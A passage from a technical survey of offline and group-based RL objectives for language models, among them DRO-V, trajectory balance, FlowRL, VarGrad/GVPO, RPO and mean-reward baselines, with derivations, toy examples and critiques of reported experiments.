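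If each prompt appears only once in the log and $V(x)$ can be any number for each prompt, then setting $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $V(x_i)=r_i$ makes every residual $r_i-r_i-0=0$. The loss is zero, but the model has learned nothing. Any other policy, even one that favours the worst responses, also reaches zero loss if $V(x_i)$ is set to the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio. With only one response per prompt, a reward of 1 could mean a good answer to a hard prompt or a mediocre answer to an easy one.

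Estimating $V$ from the data does not solve this problem. Zhang examines two natural estimators with a single response. The first averages $\exp(r/\beta)$ over samples from the reference, as in the definition of $Z$. With one sample, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average is the observed reward, so the residual is zero when training starts and any change to the response's probability increases the loss. The second estimates $V^\pi$ by averaging the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio over the responses to the prompt. With one response, the average equals the only value in it, so the loss is zero for every policy. Eliminating $V$ algebraically also fails with one response, because the remaining loss is a variance, which, as Richemond and colleagues note, cannot be estimated from one sample.

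The missing information must come from outside the response being scored. It can come from other responses to the same prompt or past statistics on that prompt, provided that the same policy produced them, or from knowing the constant in advance. Richemond and colleagues observe that a single number for all prompts would recover the optimal policy if $V^*$ were the same on every prompt. An average reward across prompts does not provide the missing constant when the prompts differ in $V^*$.

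The remaining source is similarity between prompts. Suppose a log has 1,000 prompts with the same rewards and reference probabilities as the example, so similar that a network predicting $V$ gives the same output for all of them. If the reference policy wrote the responses, about 500 are like A, 300 like B and 200 like C. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 2, so the network can no longer match every reward with its single value of $V$. If the policy also treats the prompts alike, the pooled data behave like 1,000 responses to one prompt, and the theorem applies again, with $V=1.143$. Both networks have to generalise for this to work, because a policy that memorises each prompt can fit many wrong values of $V$, and a value network that memorises can fit any policy. This makes zero training loss a bad sign on this kind of data.

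Generalisation also fails when the value network can't tell apart prompts that need different values. Suppose it can't distinguish the example prompt from the easy version used earlier, in which every reward is 5 higher. If the policy were already optimal and both kinds of prompt were equally common, the best single prediction would be 3.643, which is 2.5 too low for the easy prompts and 2.5 too high for the hard ones. Training would then raise the probability of every logged response to the easy prompts and lower the probability of every logged response to the hard ones, although the optimal policy is the same for both.

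## Learning the normaliser with a second network

A network that predicts $V(x)$ from the prompt can pool evidence across similar prompts, which is necessary when the dataset has only one response per prompt. DRO-V, the version of DRO that Richemond and colleagues tested, trains this network and the policy together to minimise the same squared residual.

### The DRO-V procedure

Each training step draws a batch of prompts, responses and rewards from the fixed log. For each example it computes the residual $t$ from the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and value network $V_\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are the two networks' parameters. This takes one pass through each of the two networks and one through the reference model. The policy generates no new text, and no reward model is necessary. The two gradients of the loss are

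$$\nabla_\varphi\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[t\,\nabla_\varphi V_\varphi(x)\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

A positive residual means the reward is higher than the value and the log-ratio together account for. Gradient descent then raises both the value of the prompt and the probability of the response. When the residual is negative, gradient descent lowers both.

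In the three-response example, with $\beta=1$, $V=1$ and the policy still at the reference, C's residual is $2-1-0=1$. If the batch contains only C and both learning rates are 0.1, one update raises $V$ to 1.1 and C's probability from 0.200 to 0.220, a log-ratio of 0.097. C's residual falls to 0.803, with about half of the reduction coming from each network. The value step also lowers the residuals of A and B by 0.1 each, whereas the policy step raises them slightly, because A and B lose probability to C. Over many examples, the value network therefore learns what the responses to a prompt have in common, leaving the policy to learn the differences between them.

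The value network has to keep adjusting because the best value for a fixed policy, $V^\pi$, changes as the policy trains. If the reference policy generated the data, $V^\pi$ starts at the mean reward, 0.9, and reaches the soft value, 1.143, only when the policy is optimal.

Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy gradient by $1/\beta$, so that both updates become the residual times a gradient. They found that this worked better, and suggest that the loss is otherwise much more sensitive to one set of parameters than to the other. The rescaling changes how fast the policy network learns relative to the value network, but not where they converge. It has no effect at their default of $\beta=1$. The $\beta$ inside the residual has to stay in both updates, because otherwise the two networks would fit different equations.

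### The experiments of 2024

Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 encoder–decoder language models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, with rewards rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset. They compared DRO-V with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels without a value network, and used PaLM 2, a larger language model, to judge pairs of responses. DRO-V won 63.4% of the comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion.

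The lead is smaller when each method is compared with the starting model. At 3 billion parameters, DRO-V beat the starting model 81.5% of the time and KTO did so 78.2% of the time. DRO-V also had more information to train on. KTO needs binary labels, so Richemond and colleagues marked a response as desirable if its reward exceeded its batch's average, which discards the size of the reward. However, they tried three values of $\beta$ for KTO and used only the default for DRO-V. The result supports DRO-V as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the learned normaliser contributes.

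An ablation on the smaller model, with training cut to 10,000 steps, bears on the normaliser more directly:

| Policy and value | Values of $V$ | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Several per batch | 76.6% |
| Separate networks | One per batch | 72.1% |
| One shared network | One per batch | 57.6% |
| One shared network | Several per batch | 55.5% |

The loss calls for one value of $V$ per prompt, although one passage of the paper describes the alternative to a single batch value as one value per token. With separate networks, letting $V$ vary within the batch added 4.5 points and won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the single-value version, as expected if the soft value differs between prompts. But a single value per batch already gave most of the improvement over the starting model, so these differences may not matter much on this dataset.

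Sharing a network lowered performance far more, by 14 to 21 points. The shared version computed $V$ from the policy's token scores, so every correction to $V$ also changed the policy. Another common design, which needs less compute, puts a small separate output layer on top of the policy's features. These results are only weak evidence about how that design would perform.

The value network's learning rate had a small effect on the win rate. Raising it fiftyfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0005, with the policy's learning rate fixed, steadily increased the win rate from 76.8% to 79.1%. The trend favours a higher learning rate for the value network, but the increase from each setting to the next was about as large as the noise in the evaluation.

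These results come from small, now old models, one dataset and one automatic judge, and the best checkpoint of each run was chosen by the same kind of judging. The error bars of about one point reflect variation across subsets of test prompts, not across repeated training runs. UltraFeedback also has several responses to many of its prompts, so the experiments don't show how well DRO-V works in the case that motivates it, a log of user ratings where every prompt appears once.

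### Path consistency, trajectory balance and OREO

The idea of fitting a policy and a value to one squared residual is older than preference optimisation. In the token-by-token form of the optimality condition, the reward at each step equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus the drop in value from one partial text to the next. Summing this over a stretch of $d$ steps gives

$$V^*(s_i)-V^*(s_{i+d})=\sum_{t=i}^{i+d-1}\left(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}\right).$$

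Nachum and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced path consistency learning, which trains a policy and a value function to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of such an equation. Their version rewards entropy and has no reference policy, so $\log\pi$ replaces the log-ratio used here. A follow-up, Trust-PCL, penalises relative entropy instead, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The equation holds on every path, whichever policy produced it, so Nachum and colleagues could train on old trajectories as well as new ones. If the path covers a whole response, the value at its end is zero and the squared difference is DRO's squared residual.

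A second line of work reached the same loss from a different starting point. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step, and training aims to make it produce each object with probability proportional to a positive score $R$. Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, do this by minimising

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\prod_t P_F(s_t|s_{t-1})}{R\,\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}|s_t)}\right)^2.$$

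$P_F$ is the probability of each building step, $P_B$ is the probability of each step when one takes the finished object apart, and $\log Z$ is a trainable number. A language model can write a given text in only one order, so every $P_B$ is 1, and the product of the $P_F$ is $\pi(y|x)$. Now let the score be the numerator of the optimal policy, $R=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The loss becomes

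$$\left(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2.$$

With $V=\beta\log Z$, this is DRO's loss times $2/\beta^2$, so the minimum is the same.

The training dynamics can still differ, because DRO-V learns $V$ and trajectory balance learns $\log Z$. Under plain gradient descent with $\beta=0.1$ and equal learning rates, trajectory balance moves the policy ten times as far as DRO-V does for the same change in $V$. The DRO loss without the rescaling moves it a tenth as far as DRO-V does. Optimisers such as Adam remove much of this difference because they adjust the size of each step to the size of recent gradients.

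OREO applies the residual to the steps within an answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems and agent tasks where the only reward comes at the end. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) writes its condition as the equation above with $d=1$. At every step before the last, the reward is zero, so the condition reduces to

$$V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

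A step that makes a hopeless solution promising should thus become more likely, even if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. After training, a search can also use the value model to keep only the partial answers with the highest values. The OREO paper reports consistent improvements over DPO and other offline methods on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Its ablations used models of only 1.5 billion parameters. The survey notes that the computation required grows with the length of the trajectory and the training of the value model.

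### FlowRL

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies trajectory balance to models that write long chains of reasoning. Unlike in DRO, the policy writes eight new responses to each prompt during training, and a program scores them. The usual method in this setting is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for its group.

FlowRL learns $\log Z(x)$ with a three-layer network that starts from random weights. The network's input is the language model's final hidden states, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and its layers are as wide as those hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues trained, the network has about 26 million parameters, well under 1% of the policy's total.

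Applied directly to responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the loss gave exploding gradients, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens and grows with length. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens, $|y|$. They also replace each reward with $\hat r$, the reward minus its group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Finally, they correct for the use of slightly outdated responses with an importance weight $w$, the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability when it was written, clipped to stay near 1. The result is

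$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FlowRL}}=w\left(\log Z_\varphi(x)+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and results on two programming benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
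|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 887 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 1403 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 1314 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 1549 |

FlowRL has the best averages, but not the best score on every benchmark. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7B model scored 54.5 with FlowRL and 64.5 with GRPO. A language model that rated the variety of the solutions gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score. Zhu and colleagues attribute this variety to matching a distribution rather than maximising a reward. But FlowRL's target includes the reference policy, so before length normalisation that target is $\pi^*$, the solution of the KL-penalised problem. The contrast between matching a distribution and maximising a reward therefore holds only against training with a weak KL penalty or none.

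The ablations vary the importance weight and $\beta$. Without the weight, the 7B average fell from 35.6 to 26.7. The best $\beta$ was 1/15, and the average dropped to 31.3 at 1/5. None of the ablations removes or replaces the partition function, so they can't show whether learning it helped.

There is reason to doubt that it did. For a fixed policy, the best $\log Z$ for a prompt is the group's average of $\hat r/\beta$ minus its average log-ratio per token. The first average is exactly zero because the rewards already have their mean subtracted. The second is zero at the start and stays small while the policy remains near the reference. The network is therefore learning a quantity close to zero for every prompt, while the reward term $\hat r/\beta$ is +15 or −15 if half of the responses are correct. Normalising the rewards has already removed any differences in difficulty between prompts.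 And since the responses come from nearly the current policy, an error in $\log Z$ acts almost like an ordinary baseline, which adds noise but little bias.

Length normalisation creates two problems. The residual is zero when the log-ratio equals $|y|\,(\hat r/\beta-\log Z)$, so if two correct answers have the same reward and one is twice as long, the longer one's target log-ratio is twice as large. An error in $\log Z$ also no longer averages out when responses vary in length. If $\log Z$ is too high by $c$, the error adds $2c$ times the gradient of the average of $1/|y|$ to the loss gradient, so gradient descent favours longer responses.

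### Does the learned partition function contribute anything?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GFlowRL* by replacing the output of FlowRL's partition network with random numbers. The numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which matched the values the network had produced in training. With the 7B model, average accuracy was 36.2 with random numbers and 35.6 with the learned function. With the 32B model, it was 44.7 with random numbers and 48.4 with the learned function.

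Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned function contributes almost nothing. The 7B result is consistent with that conclusion and with the argument from normalised rewards, since noise of size 1 is small next to a reward term of size 15. The 32B result suggests that the function does contribute. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems, so neither difference is strong evidence. The test also does not apply to DRO-V, because with logged responses and unnormalised rewards, $V$ has real differences between prompts to learn, and errors in it bias the policy.

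In the same paper, a variant labelled ConstantLogZ scored only 25.3 at 7B, far below the score with random numbers. This is hard to interpret, because a constant should do at least as well as noise around a constant. The main text seems to refer to this row as a different loss, so the comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of using a constant.

The stronger criticism is that FlowRL's training is unstable. In the public logs of one run, the gradient norm exceeded one million on 55 of 421 steps, starting at step 106, while GRPO's gradient norm averaged 0.24. Liu and colleagues also report that FlowRL failed to converge on a task that trains a model to attack other models' safeguards, and on two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. They attribute these problems to the partition network having to learn from scratch in a few hundred steps,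 while the policy starts out well trained and needs only small changes.

Their own method drops the network and estimates $\log Z$ from each group of responses, with a clip on large residuals, and it showed no such spikes. Even without the clip, its average gradient norm was 0.6, which suggests that the network caused FlowRL's spikes, rather than the lack of a clip. Still, a scatter of about 1 in $\log Z$ seems too small to produce policy gradients as large as FlowRL's. The paper reports only one gradient norm per step for the whole run, so we can't tell which network's parameters were responsible.

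More of the accuracy gain comes from the clip. At 7B, the new method scored 40.9 with the clip and 37.0 without it, compared with 35.6 for FlowRL. These scores are not strictly comparable either. Liu and colleagues reuse the baseline figures from Zhu and colleagues' earlier paper, but they sample 16 responses per prompt in training instead of eight and list different sampling settings for evaluation. The two papers also share two authors, so this is not an independent replication.

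### Failures and their training curves

The value network can lag behind the policy. The log-ratios of good and bad responses then drift together, upwards while $V$ is too low and downwards while it is too high. Plotting the mean residual alongside separate log-ratio curves for high-reward and low-reward responses helps to detect this. If the network is lagging, the mean residual stays on one side of zero for a long time.

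A short warm-up, in which only the value network trains, removes the worst of the lag, but it brings $V$ to the mean reward for each kind of prompt rather than to the soft value. If $V$ stayed at 0.9 in the toy case, the policy would settle at 0.469, 0.114 and 0.417, which scores 1.137 on the original objective, compared with 1.143 for the optimum. Stopping there would be much worse at $\beta=0.1$, because the soft value is then 1.839, and a shortfall of 0.939 in $V$ corresponds to 9.4 in the log-ratio.

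Because one residual drives both networks, either network can reduce it without being right. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, list this coupling among DRO's main weaknesses, along with the need to tune the value network. (The learning-rate sweep suggests that the tuning is not very delicate, at least for small T5 models.) On a prompt that appears once, the learning rates $\eta_V$ and $\eta_\pi$ decide how the networks divide the residual between them. For small steps of gradient descent with the rescaled policy update, the value network takes up the share

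$$\frac{\eta_V\,\|\nabla V\|^2}{\eta_V\,\|\nabla V\|^2+\beta\,\eta_\pi\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}.$$

In the single step on C, this is 0.505. When it is near 1, the value network memorises the rewards and the policy hardly moves. When it is near 0, the policy makes every response with a positive residual more likely, including mediocre answers to easy prompts.

The training loss falls smoothly in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. If the variance of $V$ across prompts approaches the variance of the rewards while the variance of $\beta$ times the log-ratio stays near zero, the value network has memorised the rewards. The loss on held-out prompts then levels off or rises. It also helps to record each network's gradient norm and clip the two gradients separately, because under a shared limit a spike in one network's gradient shrinks the other's step to almost nothing. A*-PO, described in *Understanding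 Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), avoids the coupling by estimating the optimal value before policy training starts.

The mean residual over the whole log can look healthy even when the value network is badly wrong on rare prompts. Suppose that 4% of the prompts are in a language that was rare in the value network's training data, and that it predicts a value 2.5 too low for them. If it is accurate elsewhere, the mean residual is only 0.1. Plotting the mean residual on held-out data separately for each language, task, prompt length and source makes such errors visible.

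The last drawback is memory use, which affects step time and batch size rather than the loss. Training with Adam in mixed precision takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a value network of 7 billion parameters adds about 112 gigabytes before any activations. If this forces smaller batches, all the curves become noisier. A small network on top of the policy's hidden states, like FlowRL's, adds almost no memory by comparison. However, if its inputs come from the policy itself, they shift as the policy trains, so the network has to adapt to one more changing quantity.

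## Using several responses per prompt to cancel or estimate the normaliser

A reward model or an answer-checking program can score any number of sampled responses to a prompt, and some logged datasets also have several rated responses per prompt. With such data, one can do without a value network. One can either cancel the soft value by taking differences between responses, as a pairwise loss does, or estimate it from the responses and put the estimate into the squared residual.

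### Centring on the group mean

Take $K$ responses to one prompt. Write $\ell_i$ for the log-ratio of response $i$, $r_i$ for its reward, and

$$h_i=r_i-\beta\,\ell_i .$$

At the optimum, every $h_i$ equals $V^*(x)$. The residual of response $i$ is $h_i-V(x)$, and subtracting the group's average residual removes $V(x)$, whatever its value. What remains is the centred reward minus $\beta$ times the centred log-ratio:

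$$h_i-\bar h=(r_i-\bar r)-\beta(\ell_i-\bar\ell),$$

where a bar means the average over the group. Squaring these differences gives a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(h_i-\bar h)^2 .$$

This is the sample variance of $h$, and also of the residual, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a variance. It is zero when all the $h_i$ are equal. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, a group containing A, B and C once each starts with $h$ at 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is 1. Under the optimal policy, $h$ is 1.143 for all three, so the loss is 0.

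The group loss is also an average of pairwise losses:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i}(h_i-\bar h)^2=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(h_i-h_j)^2 .$$

The right-hand side averages half the squared difference over all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. In the example the three pairs contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 2, which average 1. Each difference $h_i-h_j$ is the reward difference minus the margin, so with $K=2$ the group loss is half of REBEL's loss. Richemond and colleagues note that replacing the reward difference with a preference indicator gives IPO. For this to match the IPO loss given earlier, the indicator has to be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with each pair counted in both orders. (Their appendix prints the pairwise form with a factor of ½ where the algebra gives ¼, which only rescales the learning rate. It also writes the responses as samples from the policy being trained, although the derivation needs samples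 from $\mu$.)

The same loss can be derived from DRO. For a fixed policy, the DRO loss is minimised when $V^\pi(x)$ is the mean of $h$ over the data, and substituting this value leaves half the variance of $h$ under $\mu$. The sample variance with divisor $K-1$ is an unbiased estimate of that variance for any $K \geq 2$, so pairs and groups of 64 lead to the same optimum, and larger groups only reduce the noise.

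The group mean depends on the policy, but the training code can treat it as a constant. As Zhang points out, its derivative cancels because the deviations from a mean add up to zero. The gradient is therefore

$$-\frac{2\beta}{K-1}\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x),$$

and the weights on the responses to a prompt always sum to zero.

### VarGrad and GVPO

This variance loss is called VarGrad in work on trajectory balance. Bartoldson and colleagues' *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), which separates generating responses from learning, uses it in place of a learned $\log Z(x)$. Xu and colleagues describe this as approximating the log-partition function by the group average of all the other terms in the loss, with no gradient through the average. That average can be a poor estimate of $V^*$, and when training starts it is only the mean reward. But the derivative of the mean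 cancels, so the gradient is exactly that of the variance loss, which has the correct optimum. This also holds for responses from an old version of the policy, so the loss suits asynchronous training.

Group variance policy optimisation (GVPO), another method from 2025, also fits centred log-ratios to centred rewards. In the gradient, GRPO weights each response by its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GVPO weights each response by its reward minus the group mean, minus $\beta$ times its centred log-ratio. When the policy equals the reference, the two weights differ only in scale. As a good response gains probability, its GVPO weight shrinks, reaching zero at the optimum. Without a KL term, GRPO keeps raising the probability of good responses relative to bad ones as long as the group contains both.

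Centring requires all the responses in a group to share a prompt, a $\beta$ and a reference policy. The last condition is easy to violate in asynchronous training. Zhang uses the policy that generated each response as the reference for that response, which avoids running a separate reference model, but then each saved checkpoint has its own normaliser. If a group mixes responses from two checkpoints, the difference between the checkpoints' soft values remains in the loss. With one fixed reference policy, the responses can come from any mixture of sources.

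Like a pairwise loss, a group loss leaves the overall level of the log-ratios undetermined. It also has no gradient at the start of training if every response in the group has the same reward. If a tenth of the model's answers are correct, 43% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers. If $V^*$ were known, training on such a group could still lower the probability of all eight responses, because each would have a residual of $0-V^*$.

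### DRO-P, a batch-level shortcut

Richemond and colleagues wanted a loss that works without a value network on data with one response per prompt. They could not compute the variance over responses to the same prompt, so they used the variance over a training batch, in which each response answers a different prompt. They call this variant DRO-P, for "policy only".

The variance can be written in terms of pairs, so DRO-P is a REBEL-style loss on pairs of responses to different prompts, whose soft values do not cancel. At the optimal policy, $h_i$ equals $V^*(x_i)$, so the loss is the variance of the soft value across the batch, and its gradient is generally not zero. Training then raises the probability of logged responses to prompts with above-average soft values and lowers the rest, as happens with a value network that gives every prompt the same value. The method is correct only if $V^*$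 is the same for every prompt.

Richemond and colleagues report that DRO-P did not collapse and could beat the starting model on UltraFeedback, but that it was less competitive than DRO-V. They give no win rates. (The gradient in their printed algorithm omits the subtraction of the batch's mean reward. This hardly matters in their experiments, which used rewards with mean zero over the dataset, but it would with raw rewards.)

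### Estimating the soft value from samples

The direct estimate follows the definition of $V^*$. One samples $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them and computes

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose that a response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, that the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, and that $\beta=0.1$. A success contributes $e^{10}=22{,}026$ to the sum and a failure contributes 1, so $Z=0.9+0.1\times22{,}026=2{,}204$ and $V^*=0.770$. With eight samples, the estimate depends only on the number of successes:

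| Successes among 8 | Probability | $\hat V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.430 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.861 |
| 3 or more | 0.038 | 0.902 or higher |

The average of these estimates is 0.466, far below the true value, even though the average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of $Z$. Because the logarithm is concave, an overestimate of $Z$ raises it by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

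Almost all the error comes from groups without a success. With at least one success, $\hat V$ is close to $1+\beta\log(k/n)$, where $k$ is the number of successes. One success in eight overestimates the success rate by a quarter, which raises the value by only 0.022. A group with no successes gives $\hat V=0$, which is too low by 0.770, or 7.7 in units of the log-ratio. The correct target makes each failure 2,204 times less likely, whereas a target computed with $\hat V=0$ leaves the probability of failures unchanged. Keeping the chance of a group without successes below 1% requires 44 responses at a success rate of 0.1, and 459 at 0.01.

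A*-PO computes this estimate before training. It samples several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, stores $\hat V(x)$, and then trains on the squared residual with one new response per prompt. The stored value is not updated during training, so a prompt whose first eight samples all failed keeps $\hat V(x)=0$. Errors in $\hat V(x)$ do less harm here than on logged data, because the new responses come from the current policy and $\hat V(x)$ therefore acts as an ordinary baseline. They bias training only if old responses are reused.

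The estimate also assumes that the samples come from the reference policy. If they came from a source that produces A, B and C equally often in the toy case, the estimate would converge to 1.309 instead of 1.143. Importance weights would correct this, but they are impractical for long responses. Centring doesn't require the samples to come from the reference policy.

### Reward Partitioning Optimization

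Faye and colleagues propose a method for existing datasets, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), which they present as learning from triples of prompt, response and reward. It replaces DRO's value network with

$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)\,e^{r_j/\beta},$$

where the sum runs over the logged responses to the prompt. The formula resembles the definition of $Z$, but the definition sums over every possible response. A sample estimate should instead average $e^{r/\beta}$ without the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because sampling from the reference already accounts for it.

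With the printed formula, the target probabilities of the logged responses sum to one. If the log for the toy prompt contains A and B, their targets are 0.819 and 0.181, which leaves no probability for C, the best response. The effect is much stronger for real responses, because a few logged responses of several hundred tokens have a tiny total probability under the reference, and the targets raise that total to one. The resulting estimate of $V$ is far too low, which adds imitation of the data to the correct loss.

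With one response per prompt, the estimate is $\hat V=r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Inserting it into the loss cancels the reward and leaves $\tfrac12(\log\pi(y|x))^2$, which trains the model to reproduce the response with probability one, however low its rating. RPO therefore needs several scored responses per prompt and doesn't help when a log has only one rated response for each. Faye and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and they train on UltraFeedback, which normally has four responses per prompt.

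They report that RPO beat supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DRO with six models of up to 8 billion parameters. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4o preferred RPO's responses to DRO's in 84.5% to 89.8% of comparisons. The margins were much smaller on other benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval, where RPO's win rate against DRO was between 52.8% and 58.7%.

An ablation on the number of responses per prompt is harder to interpret. Faye and colleagues conclude that fewer responses consistently made the results worse. Their automatic metrics support this, but both language-model judges gave all six models higher win rates against the supervised baseline with 75% of the responses than with all of them. With 25%, which would leave about one response per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still won 85.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, against 89.4% with the full data. With one response, the loss in the printed formula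 ignores the reward, so the model would learn by imitation, as the baseline did, and should not beat it so often. The code may therefore compute the estimate differently from the formula.

### Using the mean reward as the value

Moonshot AI trained its large language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 with the mean reward in place of $V^*$, a simpler substitute that Xu and colleagues analyse. Training runs in rounds, and the policy at the start of each round serves as the reference and generates the responses. The loss is the squared residual with $V(x)$ set to the mean reward, estimated from the group of responses to the prompt.

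The mean reward is always at most $V^*$, and Zhang gives the exact gap when the reference generates the data:

$$V^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

In the toy case, the mean reward is 0.9 and the second term is 0.243, for a total of 1.143. The approximation is therefore good when $\beta$ is large.

This method has a close connection to group centring. It centres the rewards but not the log-ratios. Writing the mean square as a variance plus a squared mean gives

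$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar r)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(h)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)^2,$$

with $\bar r$ the exact mean reward. The first term is the group loss, whose optimum is $\pi^*$. The second pulls the policy back towards the reference. It also supplies the level that the group loss leaves undetermined, but sets it too close to the reference.

Xu and colleagues solve for the policy that minimises this loss. With $d(y)$ for the reward minus its mean, the log-ratio is

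$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\frac{d(y)}{\beta}-W\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}\,e^{d(y)/\beta}\right),$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the toy case with $\beta=1$, $\lambda$ is 0.175, and the formula gives the same probabilities, 0.469, 0.114 and 0.417, as a value network stuck at 0.9. The optimal policy subtracts the same 0.243 from $d(y)/\beta$ for every response. This solution subtracts 0.164 for A, 0.067 for B and 0.365 for C, so the best response loses the most.

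The chi-squared penalty that a wrong value adds to the original objective has the coefficient $\lambda/(2\beta)$ here, which is 0.088 in the example. With this penalty, the fitted policy scores 1.106 and $\pi^*$ scores 1.098. Without it, $\pi^*$ is better by only 0.006, but the difference between the two policies grows as $\beta$ shrinks:

| $\beta$ | Value used | $\pi(A)$ | $\pi(B)$ | $\pi(C)$ |
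|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $V^*=1.143$ | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 |
| 1 | Mean, 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.114 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | $V^*=1.839$ | 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | Mean, 0.9 | 0.286 | under 0.0001 | 0.714 |
| Near 0 | Mean, 0.9 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.815 |

The last row follows from the equation for the fitted policy. As $\beta$ approaches zero, each response with an above-average reward gets a probability proportional to its reference probability times $r-\bar r$. A single round therefore never concentrates the policy on the best response if another response is also above average, though further rounds would move the policy closer to it. This issue does not arise with rewards of 0 and 1, because all successes are equally good.

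### Why the updates are more cautious

For rewards of 0 and 1, let $p$ be the success rate of the reference. In the earlier case, with $p=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exact optimum raises the success rate from 10% to 99.96% in one round, while the mean-reward solution raises it to only 74.6%. With $p=0.5$ the mean-reward solution reaches 99.7%, so it falls well short of the exact optimum mainly on hard prompts.

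Xu and colleagues derive the general pattern for small $\beta$. The exact optimum multiplies the probability of each failure by about $e^{-1/\beta}/p$, whereas the mean-reward solution multiplies it by about $e^{-p/\beta}$, which is much larger when $p$ is small. They attribute this difference to the chi-squared term, whose coefficient approaches $p(1-p)/2$ rather than zero as $\beta$ shrinks. This coefficient is small for hard prompts, but removing all failures requires multiplying the probability of each success by $1/p$, which gives a chi-squared divergence of $(1-p)/p$. The penalty for removing all failures is therefore about $(1-p)^2/2$, which is largest when successes are rare.

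The second advantage they claim is robustness to small samples. Consider again a group of eight with one success. The table gives the target log-ratios when one computes the value from the whole group or, as Xu and colleagues do, from the other seven responses:

| Value used | Success | Each failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True $V^*$ | 2.30 | −7.70 | 10 |
| $\hat V$, all eight | 2.08 | −7.92 | 10 |
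| $\hat V$, other seven | 10 | −8.05 | 18.05 |
| Mean, all eight | 8.75 | −1.25 | 10 |
| Mean, other seven | 10 | −1.43 | 11.43 |

The correct difference between a success and a failure is $1/\beta=10$. Subtracting the same value from every reward in the group preserves this difference, so the group loss does not need to estimate the normaliser. Leaving each response's own reward out of the value subtracted from it avoids a dependence between the two, but distorts the difference. The distortion is small for the mean, where the centred rewards are multiplied by 8/7, and large for $\hat V$.

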